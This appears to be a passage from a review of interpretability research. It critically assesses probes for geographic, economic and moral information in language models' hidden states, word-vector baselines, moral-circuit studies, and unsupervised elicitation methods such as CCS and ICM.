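To separate this step from the associations themselves, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article as well as each word. An article's vector reflects the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table compares these vectors with Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, on the held-out names that have article vectors.

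| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² for places, and their R² for years of death is close enough to Llama-2's that the difference may be chance. No network processes the name, so fixed associations with the right place or person are enough for a high R².

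However, the article vectors' median error for places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia must usually be closer to the true location but occasionally very far off. Pythia would therefore be more useful for making a map. The comparison also favours the article vectors because Barenholtz tells the method which place or person each name refers to, whereas a language model has to infer it. In addition, the vectors come from Wikipedia, which was a source for the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that associations can suffice rather than as a fair competitor.

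He also notes that the largest model he probed himself was Llama-2-7B, and that larger models may do better within countries or on missing continents. He adds that averaging ignores word order, so it probably understates what word statistics can do.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz ran the same kind of test on two claims about internal states, where it is harder to say what a probe has found. Valen Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) had reported a direction in the hidden states of 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences, such as descriptions of fear, with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85–0.88 on the same sentences. The language models could also separate pain from intense pleasant experiences, but the word vectors did much worse at this, reaching only 0.66–0.71.

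For emotions, he used stories in which a character feels one of 12 emotions that the writer was not allowed to name. Word vectors picked the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even without the word "desperate", a desperate man's story still mentions his arrest, his lost job and his wife leaving. The stories came from a replication because the originals are not public, so this tests the method of avoiding emotion words, not the original data. In both cases, the original researchers also steered models with the directions they had found, and baselines of this kind cannot explain the effects of that steering.

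### What the economic results rule out

Researchers have used word vectors to predict economic statistics for more than a decade. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained a regression to predict facts such as population from the vectors of countries and cities, and its error was 30% lower than their baseline's. Barenholtz cites this work and a 2017 study by Michal Konkol and colleagues as showing that Word2Vec vectors can predict the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities. However, countries and major cities appear in much more text than rural counties do.

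Buckmann and colleagues report no baseline of this kind in the May 2025 version of their paper, but some of their results are relevant to the worry about coarse sorting.

For seven of the eight statistics that could be tested, the probe ranked the counties within a state better than the text output did in most states with at least 50 counties. The exception was population. Recognising the state alone cannot explain this result or the county estimates from the probe trained only on states.

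This only partly answers the worry, for three reasons. Within states, the probe is compared with text output that often repeats the same number, so it needs little information to do better. The probe may also be sorting counties into other broad groups, such as urban and rural, and that alone could produce a fairly accurate ranking by rent or number of businesses. Word associations can also differ between counties in the same state.

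Averaged word vectors would probably be a weak baseline for comparing counties within a state. The name "Washington County, Oregon" differs from those of other Oregon counties only in the word "Washington", whose vector mostly reflects the capital, another state and a president. A vector for the county's own Wikipedia article avoids this problem, so it is the more important baseline.

On the regional data, probes did better when the prompt named the statistic than when it contained little more than the place name, which is difficult to explain with fixed vectors of either kind. Adding the same words to every prompt shifts all the averaged vectors in much the same way, so it barely helps a linear probe rank counties. The hidden state must gain something when the model processes the county and the statistic together. But part of the gain might come from the extra words after the name, which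 give the model more positions at which to gather information about the county. A prompt with an irrelevant ending of the same length would separate the two explanations.

### Associations can still be knowledge

Even if article vectors matched the hidden states on every county statistic, the hidden states would still contain information about counties that the model fails to write down. People also learn about places from descriptions. Someone who has often read about closed mills in a town and guesses that unemployment there is high knows something about the town. Gekhman and colleagues' proposed measure of hidden knowledge does not depend on where the information comes from.

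A successful probe would not be enough to show that a language model contains a model of the economy. A table of word vectors would pass the same test, and few people would say the table knows the unemployment rate in Orange County.

The language models' advantages over word vectors support a stronger reading, but they are best established for geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) uses positions that only the prompt specifies, as in "The cup is above the table," to avoid the problem of stored associations. Linear probes on a Llama 3.2 model recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. But the word "above" is in the prompt, so an average of word vectors might recover the relation too.

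Tehenan and colleagues also found that the representation of "above and right" points in nearly the same direction as the sum of "above" and "right". The angle between them averages 6 degrees for such combinations, but only after compressing the hidden states to a few dimensions. In the full hidden states, the angle is 67 degrees. They also changed the hidden states to shift the relation that the model stated, which is better evidence that the model uses these directions.

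### A test for county statistics

Researchers could settle much of the economic question by repeating the main Bank of England test with four different inputs to the probe. The inputs would be the hidden state from layer 25, the average of the vectors for the words in the county's name, the vector for the county's Wikipedia article, and the article vector together with the hidden state. Each probe would use the same counties, labels and split by state. They would then subtract each state's average from the true figures and the estimates, and compare how well each probe ranks the counties within states.

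If the article vectors did as well as the hidden states, and adding the hidden states brought no improvement, word associations would be enough to explain the probe's success. If the hidden states added a lot within states, the model would have to contain something these associations lack. That something could still be a richer set of associations, because language models train on far more text than Wikipedia.

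A test with dates would be harder to pass using fixed vectors. A county's article vector is the same for 2009 and 2019, so a single linear probe trained on both years would predict the same change in the unemployment rate for every county. To rank counties by how much their rates changed, the probe would need hidden states in which the model had combined the county with the year.

Changing only the word order would be an even stricter test. Researchers could describe an invented county to the model and add either "The county gained the 5,000 jobs that its neighbour lost" or "The county lost the 5,000 jobs that its neighbour gained". The two sentences contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. If a probe trained on real counties consistently gave higher unemployment estimates after the second sentence, static word vectors could not explain the difference.

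## Moral distinctions decoded from hidden states

Labels for moral probes come from annotators or a psychological theory instead of official statistics, and the choice of labels determines which of three abilities a probe tests.

*Detecting moral content* means telling "She took the credit for her assistant's report" from a neutral sentence such as "She printed her assistant's report". *Distinguishing kinds of moral concern* means recognising that taking the credit is unfair, whereas mocking the assistant is cruel. *Judging* means recognising that taking the credit is worse than sharing it. A model could have the first two abilities without being able to judge. Most moral probes test one of the first two abilities, so their success is little evidence that a model can judge.

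### Moral Foundations Theory and the ETHICS benchmark

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on at least five innate foundations: care (typically violated by harm), fairness (by cheating), loyalty (by betrayal), authority (by subversion) and sanctity (by degradation). Liberty, violated by oppression, was added later. The theory also predicts that the foundations form two groups: care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. Surveys in several cultures support this division, which also predicts people's politics.

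The theory describes what people care about, not what they should care about. It also has rivals, such as the theory of Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019), which derives seven moral domains from forms of cooperation.

The **ETHICS benchmark**, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, comes closer to testing judgment. Its five parts are named after approaches to ethics. The examples below are invented.

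| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | I read my flatmate's diary while she was out. |
| Justice | Is this fair? | I stopped paying the cleaner because she had moved house. |
| Deontology | Is this a reasonable excuse? | "Could you feed the cat?" "No, I don't like Tuesdays." |
| Virtue | Does the behaviour show this trait? | Tom returned the wallet. Trait: honest |
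| Utilitarianism | Which scenario is more pleasant? | I found a seat on the train. / I stood for three hours. |

Only some of these questions are about right and wrong. The virtue part is mostly about whether a word fits a description, and the utilitarian part is about which experience people would prefer.

### Early work on a moral direction

Patrick Schramowski and colleagues (2022) looked for a "moral direction" in a language model related to BERT. They took short questions about whether to do various things, turned them into vectors, and found the axis along which the vectors varied most. An act's position on that axis tended to match people's ratings of how acceptable it was. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work in its literature review as evidence that such vectors are organised in ways consistent with human perceptions of right and wrong.

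Pedro Freire and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to human wellbeing. On the utilitarian part of ETHICS, they could pick the more pleasant of two scenarios about 74% of the time using only the main axis of variation in an OpenAI embedding model's vectors.

Neither result shows that a model separates morality from pleasantness. "Kill" and "steal" are unpleasant words as well as names for wrongs, so an axis from pleasant to unpleasant would put many acts in roughly the right moral order. A single axis also can't show whether the model distinguishes cruelty from disloyalty.

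### One probe for each foundation

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations to find out whether models make such distinctions. The study used three base models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

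Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and eight for testing. One sentence in each pair involved the foundation, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the candidate pairs from hand-written examples, and automatic checks removed unsuitable ones. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence and trained one probe per foundation at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B.

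Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but with only 16 test sentences per foundation, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The probes were also between 94% and 100% accurate at the very first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words. Most of this accuracy may therefore come from individual words, and testing a probe on static word embeddings would show how much.

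This accuracy measures only how well the probes detect moral content. The care probe, for example, is trained to separate sentences about care from neutral ones, and it could do so perfectly by responding to anything moral. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared the probes' weights to see whether all six had learned the same thing.

### Comparing the directions of the probes

A probe for OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 weights, which together define a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state in the direction of the care probe makes the probe more confident that the sentence is about care. The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is

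cosine(a, b) = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, with a care direction of (1, 0, 0) and a fairness direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both directions have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees.

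The cosines between the six probes would be close to 1 if all of them had learned to detect morality in general, and close to 0 if they had nothing in common, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine over the 15 pairs of foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The lowest was 0.19, for care and authority, and the highest was 0.33, for loyalty and authority. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern integration, meaning that the directions differ but have a component in common.

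The common component might come from the design, since all six moral probes contrast a more loaded sentence with a blander one. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These probes were just as accurate, but the average cosine between their directions was 0.013. The average rose to 0.53 when non-moral probes all used the same set of neutral sentences. Sharing neutral sentences can therefore create a large common component, but matching each sentence with its own neutral counterpart seems to prevent this.

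The comparison still favors the moral probes, because tense, number and grammaticality are almost unrelated, whereas cruelty, cheating and betrayal are all ways of treating people badly. Probes for six kinds of illness or six kinds of celebration might also share a component. Reblitz-Richardson raises the related possibility that the moral probes' shared component reflects emotional charge rather than morality, but did not run the control that would test it.

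The pattern appeared early in training. In an untrained model, the probes were right 51% of the time and the average cosine was 0.06. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy had reached 97% and the average cosine had peaked at 0.34. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the directions moved slightly apart.

### No sign of the two predicted groups

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign, at any layer of any of the three models, that the directions for care, fairness and liberty resemble each other more than they resemble those for loyalty, authority and sanctity. They would if the models organised morality as the theory predicts.

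The test could not have found the predicted grouping significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the predicted split fitted the data best, the p-value would be 0.10. In OLMo-2 1B the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth, so the p-value never fell below 0.40. This is mild evidence against a strong grouping and almost no evidence for or against a weak one.

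Reblitz-Richardson also reports that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. The published cosine similarities don't support this well, because care and sanctity were less similar than the average pair of foundations at each of the three layers with a full set of figures. A clustering method can group two directions because neither is close to the rest.

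Another analysis grouped the hidden states of moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B without labels. The clusters barely matched the six foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The hidden states evidently vary most with something other than the foundation.

### How reliable the directions are

Each probe has 2,048 weights but only 64 training sentences, so it can be accurate even if its direction is partly due to chance. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes 200 times, each time on pairs drawn at random from the same 32, with repeats allowed. From layer 6 onwards, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals.

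That figure overstates how stable the directions would be with new sentences, because each redrawn set contains on average about 63% of the original pairs. A better check used 30 short scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues had written and tested on people in 2015. In OLMo-2 7B, the direction estimated from the vignettes for each of the six foundations had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.21 with the direction estimated from the generated sentences, so the two sets are only weakly similar. With five vignettes per foundation, some of the mismatch must be noise.

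The finding that the six probes share a component is therefore more secure than any claim about a particular moral foundation, but it comes from a single family of models trained on similar text.

### Dilemmas and their component foundations

Reblitz-Richardson next examined conflicts between two foundations, with 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 possible pairs. In one conflict between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. A probe for each kind of dilemma learned to separate those dilemmas from matched neutral texts.

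The question was how much of a dilemma's direction the directions of its two foundations could account for. In the three-number example, care (1, 0, 0) and fairness (0.6, 0.8, 0) span a flat plane: by combining them, one can reach any point whose third number is 0. Suppose the direction for dilemmas between them is (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), which has length 1. The part in the plane is (0.48, 0.36, 0), so the share that the foundations account for is

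S = 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36

The other 64% points out of the plane.

For the real dilemmas, S averaged 0.118, measured at the layer where each dilemma's S was highest. The average fell to 0.044 when Reblitz-Richardson used two foundations not involved in the dilemma, and S would be about 0.001 for random directions. A dilemma's direction is thus more similar to those of its own two foundations than to those of others, but about 88% of it lies outside them. The two foundations contributed almost equally.

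The evidence does not establish Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The dilemma probes only separate dilemmas from neutral text, and nobody asked the models to resolve the dilemmas, so there is no reason to expect these directions to encode a verdict. We would also expect equal contributions from two moral foundations if the texts simply mention both.

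The large remainder has simpler explanations than tension. The dilemmas are short narratives, whereas the single-foundation examples are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson finds that this difference in style separates the two sets of directions. Noise also matters. The best match between the vignettes and the generated sentences has a cosine of 0.21, a share of only about 4%, although both directions were meant to represent the same foundation. Those figures come from a different model and a simpler way of finding directions, but they suggest that even two sets of texts about one foundation could leave most of the direction unexplained.

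### Transfer between ethical frameworks

Probes trained on the ETHICS benchmark come closer to detecting moral judgment, because its examples are labeled by whether an act is acceptable or a claim is fair. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a probe on each of the benchmark's five parts and tested it on the other four, using six models with 4 billion to 72 billion weights. If a model represented ethics as a single scale from good to bad, a probe trained on one part should work on all of them.

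Each probe did well on the part it was trained on. In Llama 3.3 70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarian probe, the weakest, reached 84%. Transfer to other parts was uneven. The deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue items, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of the justice items, about the same as guessing. Probes gave confident predictions even where they failed. Transfer also varied between model families. For instance, there was little transfer between virtue and the other parts in both Qwen models, and commonsense probes failed on every other part in a DeepSeek model.

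Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have separate but entangled representations of the five frameworks. The probes may instead have learned five question formats. Each framework's questions had their own template, and all the prompts asked for an answer of (A) or (B). The probes used the hidden state of the last token before the answer, so they may partly detect which letter the model is about to give. For one framework, "A" means that the first scenario is preferable, but for another it means something quite different. A probe that detects the letter would therefore transfer badly between frameworks even if the model used one moral scale for all of them.

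The virtue scores are also hard to interpret. ETHICS pairs each virtue scenario with five traits, only one of which fits, so always answering "no" is right 80% of the time. Unless Xu and colleagues rebalanced these items, the 67% for deontology is below that baseline.

Follow-up checks gave Xu and colleagues reasons for caution about their results. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions were only weakly correlated. When they changed the hidden states along the probes' directions, the models shifted between answers A and B but did not become more accurate, which fits the suspicion that the probes detect the answer letters.

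The third check concerned an apparent link between the probes and the models' behaviour. Xu and colleagues scored the conflict between the deontological and utilitarian probes for each scenario as

conflict = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probes' probabilities and c = 2|p − 0.5| is a probe's confidence. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6 and the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The researchers had three of the models answer each scenario ten times. Answers varied more when the conflict was high, with correlations of between 0.29 and 0.36. But hard or ambiguous scenarios might make the probes disagree and also make the answers vary, and preliminary analysis suggested that this was a real possibility.

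Xu and colleagues maintain that the uneven transfer is a sound observation whatever causes it. That is fair, but its implications for ethics depend on the cause. A stronger test would put all five kinds of question into one format and reword every scenario before testing.

### Whether models have circuits for morality

Probes show that a model contains information, but they don't show whether it has mechanisms reserved for moral questions. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues addressed this in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (June 2026) by examining which neurons became active on 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a system that uses AI to briefly describe what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a term such as "moral", "harm" or "justice", except for 88 neurons that they excluded by hand.

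The share of ethics-related neurons was about the same for every group of prompts, including 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. But on average, only one or two of the ten most active neurons were ethics-related. The wording of the prompt determined which other neurons were most active, for example whether a trolley prompt varied the switching mechanism or the people on the track. Dasdan and colleagues argue that the model assembles moral answers from general-purpose representations, and that the prompt's surface wording determines which ones it uses.

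This method can't establish whether a moral circuit exists. It could miss a circuit made up of a few neurons that are not especially active, or of neurons whose descriptions mention medicine or law. The revised paper accepts that a neuron can be related to ethics even if its description contains no listed term. The researchers also did not switch any neurons off to see whether the model's answers changed.

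Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, intervened on language models and compared morality with other norms. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two. "Comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child" differ morally, while inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip is a matter of prudence. Other pairs concerned etiquette, aesthetics, the quality of evidence or plain descriptions. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

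Liga and colleagues experimented on attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention component. For each pair, they ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the run on the better phrase, and measured how much the model's verdict changed. They had used an earlier set of pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality.

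On the new pairs, these heads were not specific to morality. Across 14 models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, they accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing the heads reduced the difference between the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for removing ten random heads.

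This is the best evidence so far against dedicated moral circuits, but removing the ten heads took away only a fifth to a quarter of the model's preference for the better phrase on the new pairs. Something specific to morality could still contribute to the rest, although similar tests on individual neurons also found no separate moral group.

In the same study, Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small added networks that re-express a hidden state as a few active features, to find 91 features in one layer of a Llama model that separated moral from neutral prompts. These features mostly detected the word "morally" rather than moral content. Their average activity on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word was changed to "morally". On moral prompts, it fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "morally" was changed to "typically".

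The results also suggest another explanation for the common component in the OLMo models. If models use the same heads to evaluate cruelty, rudeness and carelessness, the six moral directions might overlap because they all involve evaluating conduct. Repeating the OLMo study with probes for etiquette and prudence would test this.

### Comparing probes with the model's own verdicts

The economic studies test whether a probe is more accurate than the model's answers. Neither Reblitz-Richardson nor Xu and colleagues make this comparison for moral verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson did not ask the models for verdicts, and Xu and colleagues sampled answers to measure how much the answers varied.

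The models' outputs already contain most of the information about kinds of moral concern. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences, then had it complete a phrase ending in "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The most probable word matched the annotators' choice 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models also judged the simple moral pairs fairly well. Their output probabilities clearly favoured the better phrase in 57 to 80 of the 80 pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. On cases this easy, a probe can reveal only a limited amount that the outputs don't already show.

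Other tests leave more room for a probe to improve on some models' answers. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for Moral Stories, a benchmark in which a model picks the more moral of two actions. GPT-5 was right 98.8% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 74.8% and Qwen2.5 72B 49.9%. If a probe did much better than Qwen's answers on the same stories, that would look like a moral version of the Bank of England result. The comparison would also need the probabilities Qwen assigned to the two options, because it may simply have favoured one of them, like the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic question.

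Unlike unemployment rates, moral labels can reflect judgments that a model does not share. Suppose annotators label all lies as wrong, while a model judges white lies harmless and answers accordingly. A probe trained on the annotators' labels could learn to classify deception as wrong and match those labels better than the model's answers do. That gap would come from the disagreement between the model and the annotators, and would not be evidence that the model knew white lies were wrong but failed to say so.

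Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the model to predict the annotators' verdicts instead of giving its own, and by including some of the annotators' labelled examples in the prompt. The probe and the model would then be predicting the same thing. If the probe still did better than the model's answers on reworded scenarios, and better than a classifier trained on the text alone, that would be good evidence that the model contains information about people's moral judgments that it does not state.

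## Moral judgments drawn from base models without human labels

A moral probe gets some of its information from its labels. Methods that need no labels avoid this problem. They search for the most coherent set of answers, which researchers hope is also the correct one. That hope is reasonable in arithmetic, where a false answer soon contradicts a true one, but more doubtful in morality, because a mistaken moral code can be fully consistent.

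### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the first well-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Researchers write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's hidden state for both versions. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

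loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to every answer. For the question "Is it wrong to break a promise for a small gain?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for the two answers give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, with the threshold set so that half the answers fell on each side, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. The datasets covered topics such as film reviews and common sense, and none was about morality.

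The CCS loss also does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on the test set. On moral questions, a CCS probe would sort acts into two groups without indicating which group is morally wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a deeper objection, that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with an even number of words, and the reverse to all others. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so the researchers ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative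 ones, and many of its probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted her opinion.

A similar failure would be hard to notice in morality. The law, a religion's teachings and majority opinion each give consistent answers to moral questions, and a probe could find any of them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar hidden states and normalises each group separately to suppress distracting features, but a method like this can't determine which moral standard is correct.

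### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added the requirement that the labels should predict one another. Their method, **Internal Coherence Maximization** (ICM), gives every example a label and scores the whole set:

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

To get the probability P for an example, the researchers put all the other examples and their labels into the base model's prompt and read off the probability of the label yᵢ. They call the sum mutual predictability. α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to the contradictions, and they usually started with α = 50.

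Unlike CCS, ICM uses only output probabilities, so its success can't be evidence of hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it. It can only show that asking a base model directly makes poor use of those probabilities.

Consider four moral claims:

1. Keeping a lost wallet is worse than returning it.
2. Returning a lost wallet is worse than keeping it.
3. Mocking a stammer is worse than ignoring it.
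4. Ignoring a stammer is worse than mocking it.

The first two claims contradict each other, and so do the last two. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a set have the same probability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
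|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the third row follow no common standard, so knowing three of them does little to help predict the fourth. The labels in the second row reverse ordinary morality throughout. They are as logically consistent as those in the first row, and the model can partly pick up the pattern from the prompt, but they conflict with how people use the word "worse" in the training text. ICM can therefore select between a moral standard and its opposite, which CCS can't do.

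With these numbers, calling everything true scores highest, because the penalty for contradictions is too small. Wen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and found that maximising the score still left many contradictions. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and assigns the label that is most probable given all the others.
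3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent combination for the pair and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and the number of steps taken. With the published settings, a fall of 5 points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth.

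Suppose the search has reached False, True, True, False, which is as incoherent as the third row of the table. When it returns to claim 1, the other labels make True more probable. Labeling claim 1 True would contradict the label of claim 2, so the search compares the two consistent combinations, chooses True for claim 1 and False for claim 2, and raises the score from −240.8 to −21.1. The search also occasionally accepts a worse score, which helps it move on from sets of labels that no single change would improve.

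Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels. They scored 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% against 78.1% on checking solutions to school maths problems, while CCS reached 63% and 67%. But ICM can extract only a standard that is already prominent in the model. It did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

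That standard still comes from people. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that such methods are semi-supervised if the whole training process is counted. ICM needs no labels for the particular task, but the base model's training text contains a vast number of human moral judgments.

### Four base models on moral benchmarks

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions. They drew 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, and 1,024 from each of the four parts of the ETHICS benchmark other than virtue. They turned each item into a claim, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice," for the model to label True or False.

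The researchers used ICM to label the items with the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They compared these labels with direct answers from the base and chat versions, and with answers from chat models that were either given many human-labelled examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on human labels. They also fine-tuned each base model on its own ICM labels.

On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Asked directly, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance and the 70B version was right about 75% of the time. The Llama chat models did about 8 points better than their base versions, and human-labelled examples in the prompt added little. The results on ETHICS varied by type of question:

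| Part of ETHICS | Model | Base model asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | about 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

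Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. This seems unlikely, since the items mostly ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. One compares a game of hide-and-seek that made a little brother giggle with one that tired him out enough to nap. Freire and colleagues beat the 60% scored by the two smallest models using a single axis of an embedding model, so the information is not especially hard to extract from text. Small base models may instead have difficulty comparing two similar statements in one prompt.

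### Where human labels still do better

On ETHICS, chat models fine-tuned on human labels were more accurate than ICM's labels. Fine-tuning the base models on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks. On Norm Bank, fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models, all except Llama-3.1-8B. These comparisons are confounded because the human labels were used to fine-tune chat models and ICM's labels to fine-tune base models.

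Alizadeh and colleagues also trained reward models to score how morally reasonable a response is, but left this experiment out of the published version. The model trained on ICM labels was right 71.3–75.4% of the time, slightly less often than the one trained on human labels.

Fine-tuning on human labels would probably benefit more from a larger dataset than unsupervised methods would. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues studied what makes ICM work, using the tasks of Wen and colleagues. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved more than the unsupervised methods. They suggest that the model learns something new from a larger training set, whereas a small one mostly brings out what it can already do. The Norm Bank sample had about 2,000 of the 1.7 million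 available items, so the main comparison is weak evidence of how well human labels would do at full scale.

### Latent ability or a clearer task

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent capacities for moral reasoning, which ICM brings out. The simplest rival explanation is that the base models lacked the context to tell what kind of answer the question called for. Many continuations of "I think this Claim is" are more natural than a moral verdict on someone quitting a job. Alizadeh and colleagues did use a prompt designed to make base models behave like assistants, but Wen and colleagues often got results no better than guessing with such a prompt.

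Randomly labelled examples distinguish between the two explanations because they show the model the task's format and subject without revealing the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that such examples closed 53–93% of the performance gap between a base model asked directly and one given many correctly labelled examples. On their task closest to morality, judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled ones.

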